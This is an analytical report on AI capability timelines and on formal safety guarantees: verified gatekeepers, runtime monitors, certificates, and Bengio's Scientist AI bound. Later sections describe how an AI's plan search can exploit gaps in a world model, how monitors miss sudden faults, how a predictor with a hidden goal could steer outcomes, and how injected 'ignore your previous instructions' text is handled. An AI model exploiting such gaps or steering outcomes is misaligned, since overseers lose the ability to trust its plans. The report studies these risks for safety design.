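Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity*, September 2026). Somebody still has to decide what to build, review the code and find users. If those steps take as long as before, faster coding mostly adds to the work waiting for them. The same could happen in AI research if people have to choose the experiments and judge the results.

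These figures show that adoption has so far lagged behind the time horizons METR measured, so a forecast of capability can't also serve as a forecast of economic effect. The lag is compatible with METR's measurements, because an organisation can take years to reorganise around a new tool.

### What could slow agents down

Reliability matters more as jobs get longer. Suppose a month's work consists of 20 day-long steps, each of which has to succeed, and nobody corrects mistakes. An agent that succeeds at each step 80% of the time will finish the month about once in 85 attempts, while one that succeeds 99% of the time will finish about four times in five. This calculation is too pessimistic because agents can repair some of their errors, but they can only repair those they notice. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports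 that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

The biggest weakness in the evidence for short timelines is that messy work cannot be scored automatically. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole instead of running tests on it. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises METR's tasks as unrealistic. The November update addresses this objection. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

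This unevenness probably arises because developers improve models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics and warned that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. It may take months to learn whether a research direction was a good choice, so a model gets little training signal from making such choices.

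Outside software, the current length of agents' time horizon may matter more than how fast it grows. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to fields such as self-driving and operating a computer through its screen. METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. If agents' horizon in grid control were a hundredth of their horizon in software, it would be 6.6 doublings behind, which is about 19 months at the fastest growth rate and nearly four years at the slowest.

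Cost is a weaker obstacle, at least for rich companies. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, and the top tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth. Researchers evidently think the agents are worth the cost. When they were asked what they would give up to keep them for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. Few ordinary businesses could spend at that rate, so cost is more likely to delay adoption than to delay the research that produces stronger agents.

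### What forecasters expect

The earliest dates come from people who expect AI to automate AI research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025. In its fast case, agents would by now complete software tasks that take people months, and by the end of 2027 they would complete tasks that take more than a year. The group later pushed its dates back. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), the group's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, said after METR's report on Anthropic that the intelligence explosion (a runaway loop of AI improving AI) seemed to be coming in 2027 after all. Ajeya Cotra of METR said some of the evidence, taken naively, pointed to extreme superintelligence within a year. Mother Jones reports that most people in AI safety still think the extreme risks are more likely a few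 years away.

These forecasters reason more from the feedback loop than from the time horizon, so they depend heavily on evidence that Anthropic withheld. But some of their recent forecasts have been too low. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours within weeks, and by March she was calling her software forecasts much too conservative. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, below METR's central estimate for Anthropic.

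The laboratories' dates are close to the extrapolations. In June, Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that in 2027, if the trend holds, AI could do tasks that take people weeks. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though this target shouldn't count as an independent forecast. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has suggested that people may look back on GPT-6 Astra as the model with which AGI arrived. ARC Prize, which runs one of the benchmarks that Astra nearly maxed out, replied that the result doesn't prove AGI, because the benchmark's closed puzzles leave out the open-endedness of the real world.

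Metaculus users expect general AI later. In July 2026, they forecast August 2028 for the easier definition, which includes the Atari game, and October 2032 for the harder one, which includes the model car. Robotics and the adversarial Turing test probably explain much of the four-year gap, but an agent needs neither to do a month of software work.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave later dates still. In a survey in April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median dates were 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Part of the gap from Metaculus comes from the institute's stricter definition of AGI, which might not be met for years if a single occupation is hard to automate. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates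 progress. The panel's dates help estimate when AI could replace nearly all office work, but they are of little use for estimating when agents will do month-long projects.

The sceptics object to different parts of the case. The philosopher Toby Ord, who has written a series on AI and computing power, expects appreciable slowing from 2027, according to a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. If he is right, the table's seven-month column, or a slower rate, is the one to use. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, regards large language models as "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputes that Astra is AGI, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (September 2026). LeCun and Marcus could both be right even if agents go on to complete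 month-long software projects, because that threshold doesn't require human-level intelligence in general.

Naam accepts that the benchmarks show exponential growth but denies that it carries over to real work, so his objection bears most directly on the dates. He calculates that estimates derived from METR's chart are 33 times the 80% horizon on OpenAI's own tasks and 41 times that on Google's, and that the gap is widening. His evidence is the best available for work that has to be right most of the time. It is less persuasive for work where someone can discard the failures, since OpenAI's success rate on tasks of four to eight hours nearly tripled in seven months. If the 50% horizon on OpenAI's tasks keeps doubling every five months, its agents should complete half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks by about May 2027.

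## Checking a guarantee from a world model, a specification and a verifier

The guarantee that Dalrymple and colleagues propose is usually an upper limit on the chance of harm. Anyone who relies on one needs to know what the calculation included and what it left out.

### What each part takes in and gives out

The formal definition in the appendix to their paper has four ingredients:

- **The policy** is the AI itself, treated as a rule. It takes everything the AI has observed and done so far and returns a probability for each possible next action.
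- **The world model** takes the present state of the world and an action. It returns a set of probability distributions over what may happen next and what the AI will observe.
- **The specification** takes a policy and a world model and returns a value between 0 and 1, such as the probability that this policy keeps every hospital supplied for the next hour.
- **The verifier** takes the same policy and world model and calculates or estimates that value, often as a range. The system qualifies if the range falls within limits that people have set in advance.

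The world model returns a set of distributions because some outcomes have no known odds. A grid engineer can estimate from records how often lightning hits a power line, but nobody has a good estimate of the odds of each way electricity traders might react to an AI controller. The model can include several possible reactions, and the verifier has to show that the grid stays safe under all of them.

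Without a world model, a verifier could check only rules about the AI's outputs, such as a ban on opening two particular switches at once. It could not check whether opening one switch would cut off a hospital, because that depends on the rest of the grid.

### Levels of rigour

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked, not by how feasible it is. In the table, "fuzzing" means testing a system with many automatically generated inputs and adapting them to its responses.

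| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned generator of causal models, which people can test against known ones | Natural language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard set of tests |
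| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written, for limited properties that are easy to formalise | Tests generated at random from a template |
| 4 | Models proven to be sound simplifications of physical law | Logical formulas that use neural networks to recognise human concepts | Fuzzing from outside the system |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts that AI writes and people audit | Fuzzing that also uses the system's internal states |
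| 6 | | Hand-written, for comprehensive safety properties | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | The same search, aimed first at likely trouble |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | | | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, or a proof that it is zero |
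| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above, but a high grade for the verifier can't make up for a low grade for the world model or the specification. If the world model is a black-box simulator, a level 9 proof establishes only how the AI behaves in the simulator, and nobody can inspect the simulator to see how closely it resembles the grid.

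One system can combine different levels. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest level 5 for sensors and accept much less rigour for social behaviour. A grid operator might use audited physical models of the lines and transformers, a hand-written specification of their limits, and a level 9 verifier.

### From a guarantee to a running system

A gatekeeper is a verified component that lets another AI's action through only if the required guarantee holds. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis V1* (2024) proposed that people and frontier AI build one together.

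Suppose the grid agent proposes a switching plan for the hour starting at two o'clock. If the verifier can show that the plan meets the hospital limit of one in ten million, the gatekeeper releases it to the switches. Otherwise the agent has to propose another plan or leave the grid to a backup controller.

While the plan runs, a runtime monitor checks whether meter readings stay within the range the world model allows. If a reading falls outside that range, the backup takes over because the proof may no longer apply. At three o'clock the permission expires and the agent needs a new one. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend such time limits because an AI's behaviour is easier to verify over an hour than over an unlimited future.

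The backup has to work when the main model has failed, so its guarantee must rest on weaker assumptions, but it can also aim for less. In the paper's self-driving example, the backup maintains only a smaller core of safety rules. A backup for a power grid might likewise ignore cost and only keep the lines within their limits.

### A certificate for a power line

Verifiers often obtain their bounds from a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check, and whose validity implies the safety property. One common type gives every state of the system a risk score that meets four conditions:

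1. The score is never negative.
2. It is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
3. It is 0.01 at the start.
4. Until the system reaches an unsafe state or finishes its task, the expected score one step ahead is never higher than the present score.

Together these conditions imply that the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 1%, however long the system runs. To see why, imagine a gambler who starts with a penny, cannot go into debt and can find only games that are fair or worse. If his chance of ever reaching a pound were above 1%, he could stop there and take home more than a penny on average, which such games don't allow. In symbols:

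P(ever unsafe) × 1 ≤ expected score on stopping ≤ score at the start = 0.01

A supermartingale is a sequence that never rises in expectation, and Ville's inequality is the general form of this result. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) uses the same inequality to check certificates after deployment.

For example, suppose a storm has pushed the load on a power line to two steps below its limit. Each minute the load rises one step with probability 1/11 or falls one step with probability 10/11. The danger is over once the load is five steps below the limit. Let the score be 0.1^d, where d is the number of steps below the limit, so the score is 1 at the limit, 0.1 one step below it and 0.01 at the start. A minute later the score will be either 0.1 or 0.001, with an average of

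(1/11 × 0.1) + (10/11 × 0.001) = 0.01

The average equals the current score, and the same calculation works at all the other steps. The score is therefore a valid certificate, and the chance of an overload is at most 1% (the exact figure is 0.999%). The check requires no storm simulations, and anyone who distrusts the person or AI that proposed the score can repeat the calculations.

Now suppose the model leaves out a fault. In 3% of storms a switch sticks, and the line overloads whatever the controller does. With this fault included, the bound is 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.01, or about 4%. A proof checker would still accept the original proof, because every step in it is correct.

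Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for a simple case of model error. If the model's probability of being wrong at each of n steps is at most ε, a policy that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in a million per minute, the risk from model error over an hour could be as high as 6 in 100,000, which is 600 times the operator's limit for hospitals.

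To support that limit, the model would have to go wrong less than once in 600 million minutes, or about 1,100 years. No grid has records that long. The operator would need either other evidence, such as well-tested physics, or a model so cautious that most of its errors do no harm.

### Training neural networks to find certificates

Guessing a score works for one power line but not for a machine with complicated movements. In *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to act as the score. Their certificates cover tasks in which a system must reach a target without entering an unsafe region.

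*Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) improved the method. A learner program trains the network on sampled states, penalises it wherever the score breaks a condition, and can also adjust the controller. Success on the samples doesn't prove that the conditions hold between them, so a verifier divides the whole range of states into small cells.

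The verifier calculates a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the score can change between neighbouring states. It then checks that the expected score at the centre of each cell falls by enough that no other point in the cell can break the condition. When a cell fails, the verifier either splits it into smaller cells or sends the failing state back to the learner as a counterexample. The loop ends when every cell passes.

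Very small risks make this harder. Certifying a risk of one in a million requires the score to grow by a factor of a million between the start and the unsafe states, and such a steep function needs tiny cells. Badings and colleagues therefore train the logarithm of the score, which has to rise by only about 14.

The networks had three hidden layers of 128 neurons each. On four tasks with two state variables, including balancing a pendulum, the method verified a 99.9999% chance of success in under three minutes on average. With three variables, it verified 99.9999% on one task and 99.99% on another. With four, it verified 99.99% within 90 minutes, but in only five of ten runs.

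Progress stops so early because each added variable multiplies the number of cells. If each variable needs 100 divisions, two variables give 10,000 cells and four give 100 million. A national grid has thousands of variables. Splitting only the difficult cells helps, but not nearly enough to handle a system that large.

Another option is to divide the task into stages. In *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023), an agent has to cross nine rooms without touching the walls while random disturbances push it about. The direct method could not certify any route. When the researchers split the journey into three stages, they could certify the stages at 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%, which multiply to a guarantee of only 33.0% for the whole journey. None of the paths they plotted hit a wall, so a low guarantee may mean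 only that the proof is loose, not that the controller is bad.

### Errors in the world model

The best-known critique of this approach is Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Dickson mainly objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to rule out internal flaws in its software. The tool could not guarantee that the rover would land safely, or even that its computer had no defective transistor. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions to software.

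He is even more doubtful about models of living things. In 2022 researchers simulated a minimal cell of two billion atoms for 20 minutes of its life, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect model would need data about the organism's starting state, and mapping a millionth of one brain produced 1.4 petabytes.

Part of the disagreement is about how much proponents are promising. Dickson takes them to be promising failure rates of zero, but Dalrymple and colleagues also accept an upper bound on the risk, and want it to reflect uncertainty about the model. A commenter on the essay added that stopping a DNA synthesiser from making particular pathogens doesn't require simulating a human body. That is a fair reply where people can list the pathogens. But Dickson's objection applies in full to another proposal from Dalrymple and colleagues, an AI that would verify, for any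 given sequence, that the risk of harmful applications stays below a bound.

The proponents' main remedy is to use a cautious model wherever feasible. The grid operator could assume that every line is hotter than its sensor indicates and that any switch may stick. The operator can also require each plan to pass under several models. Both measures make the gatekeeper block more good plans.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that sufficiently accurate models must be possible, because an AI could endanger humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably. This argument is weaker than it looks, because an attacker only has to predict the results of its own plan, whereas the operator needs a model that covers every plan the AI might propose. The attacker's knowledge may also be stored in a neural network that nobody can audit. They argue more persuasively that every method of making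 AI safe relies on beliefs about the world, and a written model at least lets other people see and challenge those beliefs.

Monitoring can catch some of the remaining errors. Giacobbe and colleagues designed a monitor that starts with a wealth of 1 and, at each observation, bets that the score will rise by more than the certificate permits. While the certificate is valid, no betting strategy can make money on average. If the monitor raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 100, then by Ville's inequality the chance of it ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, however long it runs.

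Giacobbe and colleagues use the example of a robot that moves towards a target in tiny steps and slips backwards a quarter of the time. On a slope it slips more often, which breaks the certificate. Each slip multiplies the monitor's wealth by at most 1.75, so even if the robot slipped every time, the alarm would take at least nine steps. That may be quick enough for gradual changes, but it would not help against a switch that sticks once and blacks out a city. The mathematics also limits only false alarms, so they rely on experiments to show how well the monitor detects real violations.

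### Harms the specification leaves out

A proof covers only the harms that somebody wrote into the specification. Suppose the grid's specification protects power lines and hospitals but doesn't mention water pumps. The AI could keep the hospitals supplied by cutting off the pumps, and the verifier would approve the plan. Such loopholes are examples of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one once it becomes a target.

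Dalrymple and colleagues offer a general definition of harm. Roughly, an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and a different event would have led to a better one. To use the definition, someone has to put a value on every outcome and choose the default. For example, if the default for a village is a weekly blackout, then a weekly blackout there does not count as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues present the definition as a starting point and admit that applying it in a complex world model would be a challenge, "to put it mildly".

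Dickson points to misinformation as a harder case. A genuine photograph can mislead when someone presents it out of context, so a specification would have to account for who sees it and what they already believe.

Proponents recommend starting in narrow domains, where engineers already write safety requirements. They also suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole system when its parts are hard to specify. For example, nobody has a formal definition of recognising a pedestrian correctly, but engineers can define a collision in terms of positions and speeds. AI could help by producing cases where two draft specifications conflict, for people to decide which is right.

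Dalrymple and colleagues add that most other approaches to AI safety also need some formal objective. They are right, but an incomplete specification does more damage when it comes with a guarantee. People who see a figure of 99.9999% may stop looking for harms that the figure doesn't cover.

Someone also has to connect the words in the specification to quantities in the world model. Shallow Review's *Guaranteed-Safe AI* lists this problem, which it calls "ontology", among those the approach has to solve. Engineers who build a grid model by hand can include a variable for whether each hospital has power. A model learned from data may have no such variable, or may have one that is usually accurate but stops being accurate in a storm.

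### Traders, saboteurs and the AI itself

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a model that predicted people accurately would be an AGI, and they doubt that anyone could also make it interpretable. They propose instead that the model list what people might do, without probabilities, and that the verifier check every case. Deciding what to list is difficult. If the model lets traders do anything, hardly any plan will pass, but if it includes only what traders have done before, the guarantee no longer holds when they try something new.

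Attackers will look for whatever the model leaves out. They have already broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Proponents, following Tegmark and Omohundro, propose verifying the hardware too. Engineers would begin with simple components, such as sensors that detect tampering and erase their secret keys, and build larger systems from them.

Dickson asks how anyone would know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. It might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden backdoor, and the user of an online chatbot can't tell which program is replying. He concludes that proofs about physical systems would need intensive, continuous inspection, which frontier companies are unlikely to accept.

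Dalrymple and colleagues are more hopeful, and expect proofs to help parties who distrust one another cooperate, as verification did for nuclear treaties. But nuclear verification has relied heavily on inspectors, so the comparison partly supports Dickson. A proof can show whether a design meets its specification, but somebody still has to check that the machine matches the design.

The AI that proposes the plans can also act as an adversary, even without intending harm. Suppose it considers 10,000 switching plans and submits the cheapest one that passes. If the world model omits a danger, plans that run into it may look unusually cheap because they avoid the cost of guarding against it, and the search will then tend to select them. The storm example assumed that the switch sticks in 3% of storms whatever the controller does. When an AI searches for the best plan, the chance of running into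 a gap in the model could be much higher. Testing the model on randomly chosen plans would miss this, so engineers should also test it on the plans the AI selects.

### Proofs that are too large to find

Even with a good model and a complete specification, it may not be feasible to prove that a system meets the specification. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes an "acute need" for methods that scale to larger systems. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, speaking in a personal capacity, supports formal verification as one method among several. But in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), he argues that many papers substantially over-claim.

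Dickson accepts that AI will help find proofs, and machine-written proofs have improved a great deal since his essay. He expects AI to help little with models and specifications before superintelligence arrives, by which time it would be too late. He argues that experts have already spent millions of hours on these problems and that human-level AI would only add more experts. This seems too pessimistic about what a very large number of fast experts could do. His argument is more convincing about measurement, because extra reasoning cannot replace fitting sensors to a grid or dissecting tissue.

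Engineers can also make the proof smaller by shortening the time limit, dividing the task or replacing a neural network with ordinary code. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark described an automated system that studied a network trained to add numbers and wrote Python code for the algorithm the network had learned. His team then used Dafny, a verification language, to prove that the algorithm works for all numbers. Tegmark called this a toy example.

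Engineers can also settle for a statistical guarantee. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* cites work by Rickard and colleagues, who use the samples that trained a certificate to bound the chance that the certificate is wrong. This requires neither an exhaustive check nor a written model of the system. But the guarantee depends on future conditions resembling the samples, so it is weak against an adversary.

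A missing proof is less dangerous than a wrong model because everyone can see it. The gatekeeper blocks the plan, and the operator loses whatever the plan would have achieved. When the model is wrong or the specification is incomplete, the gatekeeper may approve a dangerous plan without any sign of trouble. An operator tired of blocked plans will be tempted to exchange a visible failure for a hidden one by simplifying the model until more plans pass.

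### Questions to ask of a claimed guarantee

1. What must not happen, and over what period? A risk of one in ten million per hour adds up to nearly one in a thousand per year.
2. Who wrote the specification, and who has looked for harms that it permits?
3. What does the world model leave out, and how likely are those events? Their probability has to be added to the stated bound.
4. What evidence shows that the model fits this particular site, including under the plans that the AI prefers?
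5. Is the figure a proven bound, a statistical one, or an estimate that may still be far off?
6. Did the verifier check the full system or a smaller version with fewer variables?
7. What does the model assume about operators, customers and attackers, and does the bound survive if they do something else?
8. How does anyone know that the installed hardware and software match the proof?
9. How soon would the monitor detect that the model no longer fits, and can the backup controller act in time?
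10. How often does the gatekeeper block good plans, and who is allowed to overrule it?

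## Checking the guarantee claimed for Scientist AI

Bengio's Scientist AI takes a description of a harm in ordinary language and estimates how likely that harm is, so nobody has to write the harm as a formula. If the description is ambiguous, the estimate should move away from certainty, which makes the system more likely to refuse. Dalrymple and colleagues want a precise specification for a strong guarantee, but Bengio told 80,000 Hours that producing one is essentially impossible wherever people and society are involved. A specification in ordinary language reaches only level 2 on the scale that Dalrymple and colleagues use, but it could cover harms that no engineer knows how to formalise, such as manipulation.

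One neural network both models the world and interprets the specification, so the guarantee depends on that network's honesty. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* calls a network honest if its answers are its best estimates, regardless of their effects. The paper argues that a dangerously dishonest network is extremely unlikely with the right training.

### From raw text to a guarded answer

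Scientist AI trains on much the same text as language models, but software first rewrites the text to separate claims from facts. Suppose a contractor reports that it has repaired a switch on the power grid. The rewritten record states that the contractor said so, with the source and date, and leaves open whether the switch works. The paper calls this kind of record a communication act. Only direct measurements, proven statements and the outputs of programs that someone has run count as facts. The software treats sentences that are neither true nor false like claims, so "Hello!" becomes a record that a particular person said hello.

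A neural network called the predictor then learns to estimate how probable any statement is, given others. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that results from taking some initial beliefs (the prior) and updating them on all the data by Bayes' rule. For example, suppose the switch had an even chance of working before the report. The contractor earns a fee for each finished job, and reports a repair 95% of the time when the switch works and 30% of the time when it doesn't. The probability that the switch works, given the report, is

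(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.30) = 76%

If a meter then shows a flicker that occurs with 5% of working switches and 60% of faulty ones, the probability that the switch is fixed falls to 21%. A language model that has learned to imitate people might still repeat that the switch is fixed.

The full calculation would cover every causal account of the world that anyone could write in words, mathematics or code, and would assign shorter accounts a higher initial probability. No computer can do this exactly, so the predictor approximates it.

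Another trained component, the explainer, proposes hidden causes. When someone makes a claim, the explainer has to include the possibility that the claim is true. For the repair report, it must propose that the switch works, and it might add that the contractor exaggerates or that the meter is faulty. The predictor gives each proposal a probability and averages over several sets of them. This makes the network estimate whether unverified claims are true, and it leaves a list of reasons that people can read.

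Ordinary code, called the scaffold, passes users' questions to the predictor and decides what to release. Before releasing an answer, it uses the predictor as a guardrail by asking how likely a named harm H is if the system gives the answer and if it stays silent. The comparison uses log-odds, where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)). The system withholds the answer if

logit Q(H | release) − logit Q(H | withhold) ≥ α

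where Q is the predictor's estimate and α is a threshold that people choose.

Suppose α is 0.5. A switching plan that raises the chance of a hospital blackout from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000 adds 1.1 to the log-odds, so the guardrail blocks it. But on a stormy night when the chance of a blackout is already 50%, a plan that raises it to 60% adds only 0.4, so the guardrail allows it. A grid operator would therefore also need a limit on the increase in ordinary probability. The rule also depends on silence being the cautious choice. On a power grid, silence carries its own risk, and the paper notes that such cases need a separate analysis.

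### Training that ignores consequences

A forecaster rewarded for accurate predictions of the future has an incentive to make the world easier to predict. Bengio's extreme example is an AI that gets people to kill one another because a world without them would be simpler. Scientist AI's training must therefore be consequence-invariant, meaning that it may score a predictor on how well it explains a fixed set of past data, but never on the effects of its answers after release.

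This excludes reinforcement learning on real-world results. Developers also can't choose between saved versions of the network by how well each performed in use. A company would find that rule hard to keep, since the obvious commercial choice is the version customers like best. The predictor may still learn to forecast the effects of actions, including the effects of its own answers, and developers may add later events to the data for a new training run.

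The paper illustrates the idea with a random walk, in which a marker moves one step left or right along a line of whole numbers. Before each step, the system publishes a forecast of the chance that the marker will move right. If it announces any chance between 25% and 75%, such as 70%, that becomes the actual chance. Accuracy alone doesn't determine which of these forecasts to give, so a predictor with a hidden goal could choose forecasts that steer the marker.

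Nothing in the example distinguishes left from right except the labels. The formal definition of consequence-invariance requires the predictor to treat such interchangeable futures alike. If b(z) is the forecast at position z minus one half, this means that

b(−z) = −b(z)

A predictor would have to push right at both +3 and −3 to steer the marker to +5 from anywhere nearby. It cannot do so, because under the equation a predictor that pushes right at +3 must push left equally hard at −3.

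However, a predictor that always pushes the marker towards zero satisfies the equation, so the equation doesn't protect against a goal that mirroring leaves unchanged. The paper's other version of the example removes this loophole by putting the marker on a ring and shifting its starting point at random, but the real world has no randomised starting point. More generally, the protection depends on how many interchangeable futures exist and whether the system's language can describe them. The paper calls this a critical caveat but doesn't analyse it. A blackout, for example, has no obvious mirror image, because blackouts can't be swapped with normal supply without changing the rest of physics.

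The paper requires this invariance only of the training process, not of every network it produces, because ordinary uneven errors in a network would break it. The paper says that even this requirement is hard to verify by observing behaviour.

### The safety bound

Training that never rewards harm could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Theorem 5.26 of *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* limits the chance of this. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind its guardrail, compared with using a system that never answers, would raise the log-odds of the harm over the whole period of use by more than a limit the designers set. The probabilities come from the Bayesian posterior.

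The theorem sorts predictors into bands by their training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the posterior. It then uses two quantities:

- **R_shell** is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the networks' starting weights are random.
- **C_bad** is the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a band.

At every step of training,

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

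The proof assumes that dangerous predictors initially make up at most a share R_shell of each band, and that training multiplies that share by at most C_bad. Their share of any band therefore never exceeds C_bad × R_shell, so the same limit holds for all the bands together.

Suppose the share of dangerous predictors is 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. If training can make them up to a million (10⁶) times more likely than their share, the chance of getting one is at most about one in a million. If the factor is 10¹², the bound rises to 91% and gives almost no protection.

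Training regularly produces networks so accurate that random weights would almost never match them, so concentration by a factor of 10¹² isn't absurd. But the theorem applies only to concentration among networks with the same loss, and the paper argues that there is no reason to expect training to favour the dangerous ones.

The paper measures neither quantity and says that neither can be computed directly in practice. Experiments could disprove a claimed value of R_shell by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find any wouldn't prove that the value is small.

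An appendix gives a simpler result for readers who doubt that C_bad is small. With enough computation, the predictor approaches the posterior, so if the posterior is safe behind the guardrail, the predictor eventually will be too. This result doesn't depend on R_shell or C_bad, but it doesn't establish when the predictor in a real training run is close enough to the posterior.

### Whether dangerous predictors are rare

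The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm usually requires many coordinated errors. The paper describes a hypothetical predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot, where the harm is severe damage to 100 healthy users. Suppose harming each user takes 100 wrong safety judgements, and one predictor in 100 would make any given error. If the errors were independent, the share of predictors that make all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

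The paper presents this number as an illustration, and its theorem doesn't assume that the errors are independent. In practice they would hardly be independent, because the same network weights produce every judgement. A network that has wrongly learned that flattery is harmless could make all 10,000 errors for that one reason. If one predictor in a thousand has this flaw, the dangerous share is at least one in a thousand.

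The appendix gives a geometric version of the argument. It treats a predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with very many dimensions, roughly one for each question the predictor can answer. Predictors in the same band have arrows of about the same length, so they differ mainly in direction. Suppose there are 1,000 dimensions and only ten are relevant to the harm. An arrow pointing in a random direction has, on average, 1% of its squared length in those ten. By the paper's formula, the chance that 10% or more lies there is below 10⁻³¹.

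Real networks' errors don't point in random directions. The paper acknowledges that its estimate can collapse if the harmful errors lie along directions in which networks can vary widely with little change in loss. A shared flaw, such as the one about flattery, could cause this, especially if few training questions test for it. The paper therefore requires training to give enough weight to questions about harm.

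Another reason to doubt the intuition is that the incompetence of a typical random network is no evidence about the share of competent predictors that are dangerous. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the guarantee protects against anything a randomly initialised network couldn't do without incredible luck, and such a network can't do much. But nearly all random networks are in the high-loss bands, where predictors are incompetent. A useful predictor is in a low-loss band, so the relevant share is the one among competent predictors.

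The paper notes that R_shell must be small in every band, and suggests using sampling methods from statistical physics to explore the rare bands. It also proposes a test related to C_bad, in which researchers would compare networks with the same loss and check whether anything that influences training, such as the gradients, predicts which networks are dangerous. If it does, training could favour those networks by accident. Researchers could try this on small models with a harmless stand-in for danger.

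### What the guarantee leaves out

Even if both quantities are small, the theorem covers only harm that arises from the predictor's own misalignment. These risks remain:

- **Honest mistakes.** Too little data or computation can produce a wrong answer without any hidden goal. The argument is about harms that need many errors or very large ones, so it offers little comfort where one ordinary mistake could black out a city.
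- **Misuse.** People can deliberately use an honest predictor to do harm.
- **Harms the data don't reveal.** If no record shows how a certain relay fails, the posterior itself may rate a dangerous plan as safe, and a perfect predictor would agree.
- **Errors in rewriting the text.** The paper lists what the rewriting software must achieve but doesn't provide a finished algorithm. If the software records the contractor's claim as a fact, the predictor will learn from a false premise.
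- **Small risks that add up.** The guardrail judges one answer at a time. If each of 100 answers adds 0.1 to the log-odds of harm and the increases accumulate, a one-in-a-million risk becomes about 2%. Designers have to show separately that the total stays within the limit.

The paper also leaves out questions designed to trick the predictor and cases where several predictors interact. According to the paper, the rewriting should provide some resistance to hidden instructions in documents, because it turns "ignore your previous instructions" into a record that somebody wrote those words. But the paper also says an attacker might corrupt the training data or the rewriting software. The proof assumes that nobody has chosen the prior or the data to steer the system's answers.

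### Objections and replies

Researchers outside LawZero do not seem to have published a detailed review of the theorem since July 2026. According to Wiblin, critics doubted before the paper appeared that the approach would be technically solid in practice. The most specific objections are in the paper itself.

The predictor might learn to report what people believe even when someone asks it for the truth. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, an older forum post, describes the problem with two imaginary models that have the same picture of the world and make the same deductions. One turns its conclusions directly into answers, while the other predicts what a person would say and repeats that. Their answers are identical wherever people are right, so comparing them with correct human answers can't show which of the two models the training has produced.

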